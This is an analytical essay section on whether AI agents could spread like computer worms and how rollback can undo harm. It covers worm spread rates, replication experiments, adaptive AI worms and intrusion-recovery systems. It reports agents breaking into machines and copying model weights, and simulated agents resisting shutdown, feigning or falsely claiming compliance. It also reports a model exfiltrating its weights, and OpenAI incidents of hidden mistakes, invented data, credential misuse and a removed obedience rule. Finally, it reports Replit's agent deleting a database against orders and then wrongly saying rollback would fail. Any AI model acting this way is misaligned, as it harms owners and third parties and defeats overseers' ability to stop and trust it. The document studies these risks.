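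The deadlines shrink quickly as worms get faster. To keep a worm that tried 100 addresses a second to 10% of vulnerable machines, defenders had 3 minutes if they blocked addresses or 18 minutes if they filtered content. At 1,000 addresses a second, they had 2 minutes even if they filtered content.

These figures assume that every machine on the internet takes part. In a more realistic version, only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, which covered more than 99% of routes. A worm trying 100 addresses a second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters came on, because it spread through the few open routes. When the customers of half of all networks did the filtering, even Code Red reached at least 10%. Where the filters were mattered more than how many organisations used them, because a few large carriers handle most of the traffic between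 other networks.

Some measures slow a worm without removing any copies. One proposal was to limit how often a computer could contact machines it had not contacted before. Moore and colleagues noted that this could slow the spread by up to a factor of ten if every computer did it, but growth would still be exponential. In the example of the shop's agent, a tenfold cut would stretch the doubling time from 3 days to 30, so a team arriving after a month would find 2 copies instead of 1,024. The delay is very useful if a team does arrive to remove the copies.

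The Slammer worm showed in January 2003 that the fast worms in these simulations were realistic. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to the same group's *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. An hour's delay in responding to Code Red meant about three times as many infected machines, while a response to Slammer after an hour would have come 50 minutes after the spread was over.

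Administrators responded well to Slammer, and many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour. This was easy because the worm used a channel that few other programs needed. Moore and colleagues concluded that the blocking did nothing to limit the number of infected machines. They also described a worse worm that would spread for ten minutes and then go quiet. Defenders might take hours or days to realise that anything had happened, and might never identify many of the infected machines. In the terms used for epidemics, θ would be close to 100%.

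Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw months before Slammer appeared. The worm spread so fast that only work people had done before it started, such as installing the patch, was useful.

### When removal gets harder

So far μ has depended only on the defenders, but an adaptive hazard can lower it. Suppose the team chasing the shop's agent starts by removing 30% of the copies a day, but the copies learn which traces reveal them, so the removal rate falls by 2% of its value each day. The number of copies drops from 1,024 to about 290 in three weeks, then starts to rise because removal has become slower than copying. By day 47 there are 1,024 copies again. If the removal rate had stayed constant, only one copy would have been left about a week after that.

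The 2% is invented, and nobody has measured the figure for AI agents. *Internet Quarantine* gives an idea of how much disguise can help a worm. A polymorphic worm regularly changes the form of its code, so it may look different on every machine, and defenders then need a separate filter for each copy. Filtering becomes no better than blocking addresses, and the deadline for a worm like Code Red falls from two hours to 20 minutes. Such a worm isn't strictly adapting, because it changes form whether or not anyone is looking for it. An agent that changed only the features defenders were searching for could get the same advantage with less effort.

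People can also adapt a harm so that it spreads faster. The first version of Code Red spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses and kept trying machines that were already infected. A week later, a new version gave each copy a different list and infected 359,000 machines. A defender who had measured λ during the first week would have badly underestimated it in the second.

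Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, apply the same arithmetic to AI agents that pay for their own computing. If someone else pays, the agent stops when that person shuts it down. If the agent earns its own money but runs on one rented server, the hosting company can still stop it by closing the account. Once it can rent other servers and start copies of itself there, closing one account is not enough, and the line of copies continues if

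λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left-hand side is the rate at which working copies come online, and the right-hand side is the rate at which people shut them down, so this is the same condition as λ > μ. Money limits the left-hand side, because each copy has to earn at least what it spends on computing, tools and failed attempts. To double every three days, each copy would also have to save the price of a new one in that time. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods, and that agents often break something when they modify themselves, but they still think such agents are a near-term possibility. The most advanced kind they describe would change its tactics when platforms acted against it, which would lower the takedown rate.

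They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common these agents are, but not whether they exist. Their own condition, however, suggests that any particular line of copies would die out if companies could keep the takedown rate above the spawn rate. Somebody could launch another line, but that would take a new decision by a person, and the line would start from a small number of copies.

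Defenders adapt too, as the shorter delays in Hong Kong and the late rush to patch against Code Red show. Over months, the outcome depends on whether μ rises or falls, and a single early measurement isn't enough to determine that.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes averages, and small outbreaks depend heavily on luck. An outbreak can die out even when *R*₀ is above one, although *AgentWorm* states that any such value guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. If each copy faces the same independent chances of copying itself and of being found, a line starting from *n* copies dies out with probability (μ/λ)ⁿ when μ is smaller than λ. If μ is half of λ, that probability is 50% for a single copy and about one in a thousand for ten. Early removal therefore helps even more than the doubling times alone would indicate. Luck can also make a worm spread faster than average. In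 the *Internet Quarantine* simulations, the average worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but the luckiest 5% had infected more than 80%.

Real copies don't meet targets at random either. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models bad behaviour passing between AI agents through shared text and files. It warns that limited capacity, repeated contact between the same agents and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold, so people have to estimate *R*₀ separately for each system. A daily percentage is also the wrong way to describe removal if all the copies rent servers through one account, because the hosting company can remove every one in a minute. The same would be true if every copy depended on one wallet that its developer could empty. Qu and colleagues think this arrangement is likely to appear early because it is profitable for developers.

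Agents might also need each other to spread, but the equation gives each copy the same spread rate whether there are two or two thousand. *Ecology of AI Agents: Collaboration Creates a Population Threshold for Takeoff* (2026) proposes a minimum population for growth. Ecologists call a similar pattern the Allee effect, in which a small population does worse because its members have too few others to help them. If AI agents work like this, a clean-up team only has to get the number of copies below the threshold, without finding every one. But a group above the threshold could grow faster than its early record would suggest.

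Finally, the equation gives the number of copies, but the damage may depend on something else. Slammer infected about a fifth as many machines as Code Red and carried no malicious instructions, but its traffic overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of action. Administrators installed filters within the hour, too late to save the vulnerable machines from infection, but the filters removed much of the traffic that was causing the harm.

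## Whether AI agents can already persist, copy themselves and adapt

The arithmetic of spread applies to AI agents to the extent that they can persist, copy themselves and adapt. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, although they were improving at some relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Researchers have since tested persistence, replication and adaptation more directly. The evidence is clearest for replication, partly because it is easy to check whether the second copy answers questions.

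### Copying a model to another machine

To copy itself, an agent has to get into another computer, move its model's weights there, start the model and connect it to the tools that make it an agent. The copy then has to be able to do the same.

Early tests of self-replication did not require agents to break into the machine where the copy would run. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave agents direct access to it, and 11 of the 32 models they tested made a working copy. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

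Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, also tested whether an agent could break into another computer. They simulated two computers on one server. One ran the agent, and the other ran a web application with a single easy flaw, no defences, and login details stored where an intruder would find them. They gave the agent one instruction, which was to break in and set up a working model on the second computer. A run succeeded if that model then answered requests.

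| Model that did the work | Released | Weights it copied | Successful runs, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | – | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
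| Qwen3.6-27B | – | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models copied another model's weights because their own are on their developers' servers, where the agent can't reach them. Air and colleagues gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 81% therefore measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 could install another company's model on a machine it had broken into. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but less reliably.

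The older Claude model, Opus 4, gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but moved the weights in only 8. The rise from 6% to 81% mostly reflects better handling of a very large file and the software that runs it. It is weak evidence of how much Claude improved at breaking into defended machines, because this target was easy even for Opus 4.

Leaving out refusals also raises the percentages. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, and if those runs count as failures, its success rate falls from 33% to 15%. But refusals are weak protection. Air and colleagues found that whether a model refused depended heavily on how the request was worded, and anyone with an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

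To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues started new runs from successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and gave them targets with different flaws. The success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy would have to try about 17 targets in its lifetime to leave one successor on average (*R*₀ = 1). At the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved on the first target, a copy would need to try about three.

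In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had prepared the targets and arranged for each machine to find the next one under the same name. They ended the experiment after the third copy, which was working and could have continued.

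Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. Copying at that pace, the agent would run out of suitable machines long before most companies noticed it. But the model it copies, Qwen3.5-122B, has about 119 gigabytes of weights and needs two data-centre graphics processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Few servers on the open internet have such hardware. Air and colleagues think finding ones that an agent could also break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, though they did not test this step.

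### Smaller models and household devices

An agent would have far more machines to choose from if a small model could run on household devices. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic examined this possibility in October 2026 and found that a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) could get a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

They also bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they split the model across all 15 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so this is very roughly 18 words a minute, and a thousand-word plan would take about an hour.

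For the copying test, Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to imitate Android devices and started a worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

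The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two large simplifications in the test. The imitation devices let anyone in without a login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real success. The devices were also too small to run the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman's warning that a replicator would have no central point to shut off therefore applies to a later version, which would run entirely on the devices it had infected.

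They roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Saxton tested a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap computer that controls some of the devices in the house, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

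Saxton's result is anecdotal, but it illustrates a trade-off. The cheapest devices are the most numerous and often the least secure, but they can run only the weakest models. An agent can overcome this limit by spreading one model over many devices, as Zhou and Freeman did, but it then works slowly and depends on every device staying connected.

### A worm that plans its attacks

A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and people can stop it by patching the flaws those attacks use. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that instead chooses its attacks using an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The model examines each machine, plans an attack on it, and tries something else if the plan fails. The researchers gave the worm no means of hiding and withheld details that would help someone rebuild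 it.

The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. They had planted common weaknesses on these machines. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm found 31.3 weaknesses, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest line of copies reached seven generations.

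The paper's counts are clearer than its percentages, which have different denominators. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network and copied itself to 61.8% of it. The first figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses, and the second is 20.4 divided by the 33 machines. Dividing 23.1 by the number of machines instead would give 70%.

The worm grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling about every day and a half on average. At that rate, people would have to remove more than a third of the copies every day to keep the number steady. The worm probably spread faster early on, when it still had plenty of targets.

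Three of the weaknesses the worm exploited became public in 2026, after its model's training had ended. The worm read published security notices during the experiment and worked out attacks from them. Defenders rely on those notices too. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused worldwide disruption even though a patch for the flaw they used had been available for months. Guan and colleagues warn that an AI worm could act within days of a notice, before many organisations had installed the patch.

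Patching a flaw still protects against that flaw, but it does less to stop a worm that will look for another one. These results concern unfamiliar machines and newly published flaws, so it is harder to judge from them how well the worm would cope with people hunting it. A worm that doesn't try to hide should be fairly easy to notice, so a criminal would have a strong reason to make it hide.

Zhou and Freeman found a simpler kind of adaptation. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A line of copies can improve this way without anyone retraining the model.

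### Why captured machines leave no central switch

Most AI agents send their requests to a model on a company's servers. The company can refuse those requests, limit their number or close the account. Without a model to plan its next step, the agent stops, wherever its other software is running.

Guan and colleagues' worm does not depend on a company in this way, because it installs its own copy of the model on each machine it captures that has a suitable graphics processor. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, such as a connected camera, send their requests to one of these machines. If an administrator cleans that machine, the copies that relied on it may lose their model, but copies elsewhere can keep using models on other machines. No company can stop the worm by closing an account, so somebody has to clean or disconnect the captured machines, which may belong to many different owners.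 The owners also pay for the computing, so each extra infection costs the attacker nothing.

Some machines are still more important than others. An office might have hundreds of connected devices but only a few computers that can run the model. Defenders who isolated those computers first could leave the copies on weaker machines unable to plan anything. But Air and colleagues point out that running a large model looks much like ordinary work at companies that use AI, so these computers may be hard to identify.

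### Whether agents resist being stopped

Even without copying itself, an agent might persist by resisting removal. Most of the evidence about resistance comes from simulations. *SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent simulation study, contains 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself. The agent may have to decide whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement, give up some computing power, or report its own mistake.

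The study covered 15 models from six developers across 6,944 episodes. In 26.4% of them, the agent acted to prevent, delay or reverse the step that would have stopped or restricted it. The step never happened in 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes. Rates for individual models ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Few agents refused outright. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken it. Anyone who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had complied. Zhang and colleagues found these cases by comparing what the agents wrote with logs of what they did.

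The agents seemed to resist for different reasons. They blocked the step in 24% of episodes when it meant permanent deletion and in 12% when it meant a restricted mode, which suggests that what happened to the agent made a difference. But some agents seemed to be protecting their work. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and erase its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when that memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, a situation in which a person might hesitate too.

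The 26.4% is not an estimate of how often agents resist in ordinary use. The scenarios encourage resistance in several ways at once. Another AI model plays both the person and the computer system, and the simulated person says nothing more after handing over the decision. Zhang and colleagues also count as resistance some behaviour that many owners would welcome. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, had a rate of 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. Most importantly, an agent that ignores a request to shut itself down is still running on somebody's computer, and that person can usually switch it off.

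METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* that unauthorised agents inside AI companies could get started but would not survive a determined effort to shut them down. An AI company is well placed to make that effort because it controls its own accounts and computers. It would not have that control over copies of an open-weight model on strangers' machines.

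Researchers have also looked at whether models try to copy themselves without being asked. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Other experiments produced attempts by giving models a strong reason to copy themselves. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring mainly about accidents, because a person who wants to release a self-copying agent doesn't need it to start copying itself unprompted.

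### How far the laboratory results carry over

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, said the experiment in Anthropic's study "was engineered to succeed". In remarks that Nolan quotes, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the targets required no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index.

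These objections are fair when it comes to real-world danger. The instruction to spread matters least, because the author of a worm would give the same instruction. The missing login matters much more. Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues did require their agents to break in, but the researchers had planted weaknesses in the target machines. A company that patches promptly, separates its networks and watches its traffic would be a harder target than any of these machines.

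The size of a model's weights is another practical difficulty. The Slammer worm was only 376 bytes. The weights that Claude copied were about 300 million times larger, and would take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit per second, or more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Experts told Live Science in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving so much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. This objection is weaker for smaller models and for unmonitored networks, which include most home networks.

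Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but the ability to work out what to do with a device the program's author never considered is newer. The history of worms is only partly comforting, since some spread widely even though people understood exactly how they worked.

Agents have also broken into real systems that nobody had weakened for an experiment. After OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 intrusion by its models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security test runs. It found that three of its models had compromised systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models were supposed to find information that testers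 had hidden on practice machines. Such events were rare in these tests, and breaking into a system is only the first step in copying a model there.

The February judgement of the *International AI Safety Report* therefore needs some revision. Agents have now carried out the whole cycle of breaking in, copying a model and starting again, on networks where researchers supplied the weaknesses. One agent planned a different attack for each machine. Nobody has yet published a test in which an agent keeps a population of copies going against a capable team trying to remove them. Claude Opus 4.6, which achieved the 81%, came out in February 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

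### OpenAI's 19 cases

Reports of misbehaviour outside these experiments give some idea of what agents do when nobody has asked them to spread. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents, most from May or June.

Six of these came out in September, when OpenAI began a new disclosure system that also covers attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. All six happened during training or evaluation (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). They included concealed mistakes and invented data, as well as misused login credentials, files that agents moved online, and communication between environments (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Another agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency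 push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more cases followed in October and involved financial, medical and government data.

The descriptions are too short to classify all 19 cases one by one, but they do allow a rough sorting by type of behaviour.

| What the agent did | Likely type | What would make it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hid a mistake or invented data | One-off | Other people or models build on the false data |
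| Misused login credentials | One-off if the owner changes them | The agent created another way in |
| Moved files online | One-off act with a lasting result | Other people copy the files |
| Reached financial, medical or government data | One-off if access has ended | The agent kept its access |
| Communicated between environments | Possibly continuing | Another agent acts on the message and passes it on |
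| Removed an obligation to obey | Possibly continuing | Later agents use the changed instructions |

Most of these behaviours look one-off. If an agent invents a result and finishes its task, people can correct the false result without having to find the agent. This is good evidence that ordinary recovery can deal with much of what goes wrong.

Communication between environments is the most worrying type, even though it may have done no damage. Developers keep environments separate so that a failure in one cannot affect another. If an agent leaves a message that changes what a second agent does, shutting down the first agent is no longer enough to stop the effects. The harm becomes self-perpetuating only if the second agent passes the message on or the message stays where later agents will read it.

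Even a one-off harm can last a long time before anyone responds. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Nothing suggests that those two cases involved copying, but the response would have been just as late if they had.

OpenAI compiled the list itself, so it also includes only cases that OpenAI noticed and decided fell within its rules. A persistent agent that hid well would be the least likely to appear on it. The share of one-off cases among the 19 is therefore not a reliable guide to their share among all failures.

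### How much damage AI help could add

Even without spreading by itself, an AI agent could make worms more dangerous by helping a person write an ordinary one. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated this risk in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. They concentrated on worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data. They estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. WannaCry happened to contain an off switch that halted it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused around $100 billion of damage.

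In their account, the hardest part of making such a worm is finding an "elite exploit", a way of taking control of widely used software without any action by the user. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Both worms appeared within two months of the leak. Many people were apparently willing to release a worm once somebody else had found the exploit, and AI might find exploits for them.

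Halstead and Righetti considered a scenario in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with the best AI models, could develop an elite exploit in three months. They assumed by default that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards. In that scenario, expected damage from the first major worm of the year rises by roughly between $1 billion and $10 billion. Expected damage weights each possible outcome by its probability, so an extra 10% chance of a $10 billion worm adds $1 billion.

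They also asked security experts and people with strong forecasting records for direct estimates. In the same scenario, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of total damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how capable medium-skilled attackers are and how willing governments would be to launch a worm. Halstead and Righetti describe their figures as a guide to the order of magnitude. The estimates also concern people who use AI to find exploits for data-damaging worms. This is a narrower danger than a worm that makes new plans as it spreads, like Guan and colleagues'.

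Respondents thought that keeping models on company servers with safeguards would reduce the risk, and that giving trusted defenders the models four months before everyone else would too. Several doubted that four months would be enough.

The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti did not think the threshold had been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they wrote that both forecasts now looked conservative.

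## What rollback can and cannot undo

Rollback can remove harmful software and undo its damage in one step. But it changes only the machines that people restore, and it can go back no further than their oldest saved copy.

### Saved states and logs

A system that supports rollback regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of its files and anything else it needs to restart from that point. Many systems also log what happens between checkpoints. After a crash, such a system loads the last checkpoint and replays the log to recover later changes.

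Suppose the online shop saves its database at midnight and logs every change after that. If the server crashes at 3 p.m., the shop can load the midnight copy, replay the day's orders and lose nothing. If an AI agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., the log also contains the deletion, so replaying the whole log would delete the database again. Somebody has to stop the replay just before that command or remove it from the log.

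The standard rollback methods deal with crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) assumes that a program that fails stops running, and leaves out failures in which it keeps running and does the wrong thing. The best recovery from a crash repeats every recorded event in its original order, but after a break-in that would repeat the break-in too.

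When computers are connected, rolling back one can force others to roll back too. If the shop's server sends an order to the warehouse's server and then returns to a checkpoint from before the order, the warehouse has an order that the shop has no record of. To make the records agree, the warehouse has to roll back too, and so may the delivery company. In the worst case, called the domino effect, each rollback forces another until every computer is back in its initial state. Systems can avoid this by coordinating their checkpoints so that the saved states agree with each other.

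### Output commit

Rollback cannot undo some effects on the outside world. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has handed to a customer. They call this the output commit problem. Before a system sends any output to the outside world, it has to make sure that it will never need to roll back to a state from before the output was sent.

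A bank can do this by having the cash machine pay out only after the withdrawal is recorded in storage that survives crashes. If the computer fails just after the payout, the bank still knows that the customer has the money. This works well for crashes because the customer was supposed to get the money. If a thief made the withdrawal, the bank has a record of the theft, but the record doesn't recover the money.

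An AI agent's outputs can include emails, payments, commands to other companies' computers, and a copy of itself on a rented server. After the owner restores the computer the agent ran on, the copy can keep working and may get back onto that computer, whereas an output such as a printed page does nothing more.

### Rewind, repair, replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built a form of undo that lets people correct a past mistake and keep what happened afterwards, and applied it to an email server. The administrator first rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a time before the problem began, and then fixes the problem. The system then replays all the user requests and incoming mail that the server had received since that time.

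Suppose a misconfigured spam filter has been throwing away real messages for a day. Restoring an ordinary backup would bring back the old filter settings but lose the day's mail. With Brown and Patterson's system, the administrator rewinds the server by a day, corrects the filter and replays the deliveries, and the missing messages arrive. This works because the system logs requests, such as "delete this message", rather than the changes they made on disk, so the repaired server can handle the same requests differently.

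In tests with 10,000 simulated users, the undo system added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail. Three weeks of logs would fit on a 120-gigabyte disk. Rewinding took about ten minutes, and replay handled requests 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at the busiest time of day. At that load, replaying a week of requests would take more than five days, so the later a problem is found, the longer recovery takes, even when the cause has stopped.

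Users may already have read a message that the corrected filter would remove, so Brown and Patterson had the system leave a note in the mailbox explaining such changes. When the server rejected a message, the system immediately notified the sender that delivery had failed and that the server would keep trying, but it waited about four hours before sending the final rejection. An administrator who fixed the server within that time could still deliver the message. After the final rejection, the system would not deliver the message on replay, because the sender might already have responded to the rejection in ways the system could not detect. Brown and Patterson did not attempt to unsend email that had left for the wider internet.

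A similar delay would help with AI agents. If a company holds an agent's payments for four hours, it can cancel a wrong one in that time. It could not delay work that has to happen immediately, and it would have to stop the agent from sending anything by another route.

### Removing an intruder's changes

Brown and Patterson hoped that undo might also repair the damage done by hackers. But their log contains only requests that arrive through the mail system, and an intruder who guesses the administrator's password can bypass that system. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed to remove an intruder's changes and keep everyone else's. Retro records activity throughout a computer, including which program read or changed which file.

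The administrator first has to find the action that let the intruder in. Retro cancels that action and restores the files it changed. It then reruns later actions that depended on those files, using the corrected contents. If a program would read the same data as before, Retro does not rerun it. Otherwise, almost everything that happened after the break-in might need to be repeated.

Legitimate work can depend on an attack in unexpected ways. In one test, an intruder, Eve, created an account, and the administrator later created one for a real user, Alice. The computer gives each new account a number, and Alice's number depended on Eve's account already existing. Removing Eve's account and repeating the later steps would have given Alice a different number, and Retro would then have had to repeat everything Alice did. Kim and colleagues added a special rule that kept Alice's original number.

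Retro recovered from all ten attacks in Kim and colleagues' tests. Six recoveries needed no human help, and two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker. In the other two, users had to redo some of their work. One of these attacks replaced the login program, so every later login was suspect. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that asking all those users to repeat their sessions would be impractical on a real system.

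How much Retro slows a computer and how much log data it produces depend on how busy the computer is. On a single processor core, a website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced about 4 gigabytes of logs a day. At that rate, a two-terabyte disk would hold more than a year of logs. The heaviest workloads ran up to 127% slower and would fill the disk in about two weeks. Once Retro has deleted the logs from the time of an intrusion, it can't undo that intrusion. It also relies on the attacker not having tampered with the logs, the checkpoints or the core of the operating system, and it repairs only one machine.

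Several of the same researchers later worked on intrusions that spread. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE* (Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich) describes an early prototype that follows an attack between machines in a cluster. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) then presents Aire, a system for services that belong to different organisations. Suppose an attacker breaks into the service that controls a company's permissions and uses it to change staff records on another service. With Aire, the first service cancels the attacker's request, identifies the messages it should never have sent, and sends the second service a request to delete or replace them. The second service repairs itself and passes on any further corrections.

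Aire has no central coordinator, because the services have no reason to trust one. A service that is offline gets its corrections later, and the others don't wait for it. If they did, an attacker could block the whole recovery by adding a server that never answered. Each service also has to check who is requesting a repair, since an attacker could forge a request to delete something.

Chandra and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind, so they constructed four, and Aire recovered from them. Adapting each existing application took fewer than 100 lines of code, and one application needed 19–30% more processor time. The most important limit is that Aire repairs only services that run it. For any other service, it can only notify the administrator that a repair is needed. This may be acceptable for companies that plan ahead together. But a worm spreads to whatever machines it can get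 into, and most of their owners will not have installed the same repair software.

### Four conditions for ending a harm

Rollback ends a harm if a clean saved state exists, the effects did not spread beyond what people restore, the cause is neither in the backup nor still active elsewhere, and people have blocked the route by which it entered. For one-off harms, people can usually meet most of these conditions with little effort.

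| Condition | After a one-off deletion | When the cause keeps acting |
|---|---|---|
| A clean state exists from before the compromise | The damage is usually obvious, so recent backups are clean | A dormant cause may be in every backup that people have kept |
| The effects stayed inside what people restore | True if the agent changed only the database | Copies may be on machines that belong to other people |
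| The cause is neither in the backup nor active elsewhere | True, because the agent has stopped | One surviving copy can infect the restored machine |
| People have closed the way in | Prevents a repeat if somebody runs the agent again | The cause can return at once, and an adaptive one may find another way in |

Persistence makes it harder to find a clean state. Mandiant reports a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, so in about half of such cases, a company that keeps backups for only 10 days would have none from before the break-in. Keeping backups for longer helps, but a company that restores an older one loses more of its recent work or has to replay it. Backups also have to survive the attack. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya with the help of one copy of essential data that happened to be offline.

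If the cause of a harm can replicate, its effects can escape a rollback and copies of it can survive elsewhere. For example, any infected computer on a network can reinfect a restored one, so the administrator has to restore all the infected computers before reconnecting any of them. Even that fails if one goes unnoticed.

Failing to contain the effects is less serious for a one-off harm than for a self-perpetuating one. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person and stops, a rollback can't retrieve the list, but the agent won't send another one. If the agent has sent out a working copy of itself, that copy can cause more harm from outside the shop.

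Restoring a machine before closing the way in can let the same intruder back onto it. Agents returned after a rebuild at OpenAI in July 2026.

### A database that came back

The Replit incident of July 2025 was a nearly ideal case for rollback. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent and had told it to make no changes. But it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

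The agent then told Lemkin that rollback would not work. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent was wrong and "the rollback did work". A clean copy existed, nothing outside the database needed restoring, the deletion was over, and nobody had to hunt for the agent. Lemkin might still have lost the data by believing the agent, so people should check what their backups contain before an emergency rather than rely on the agent that caused it.

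Replit then acted to prevent another deletion. Fortune reports that it began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. The data could safely be restored before these changes because the agent was not trying to delete it again. If it had been, Replit would have needed to block its access first.

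### What undo tools for agents cover

According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverted files, database changes and the "AI conversation context", meaning the messages between the user and the agent. Reverting the conversation is useful if something in it misled the agent, which might otherwise read the same text and repeat the mistake. But it also removes any correction the user has given since the checkpoint.

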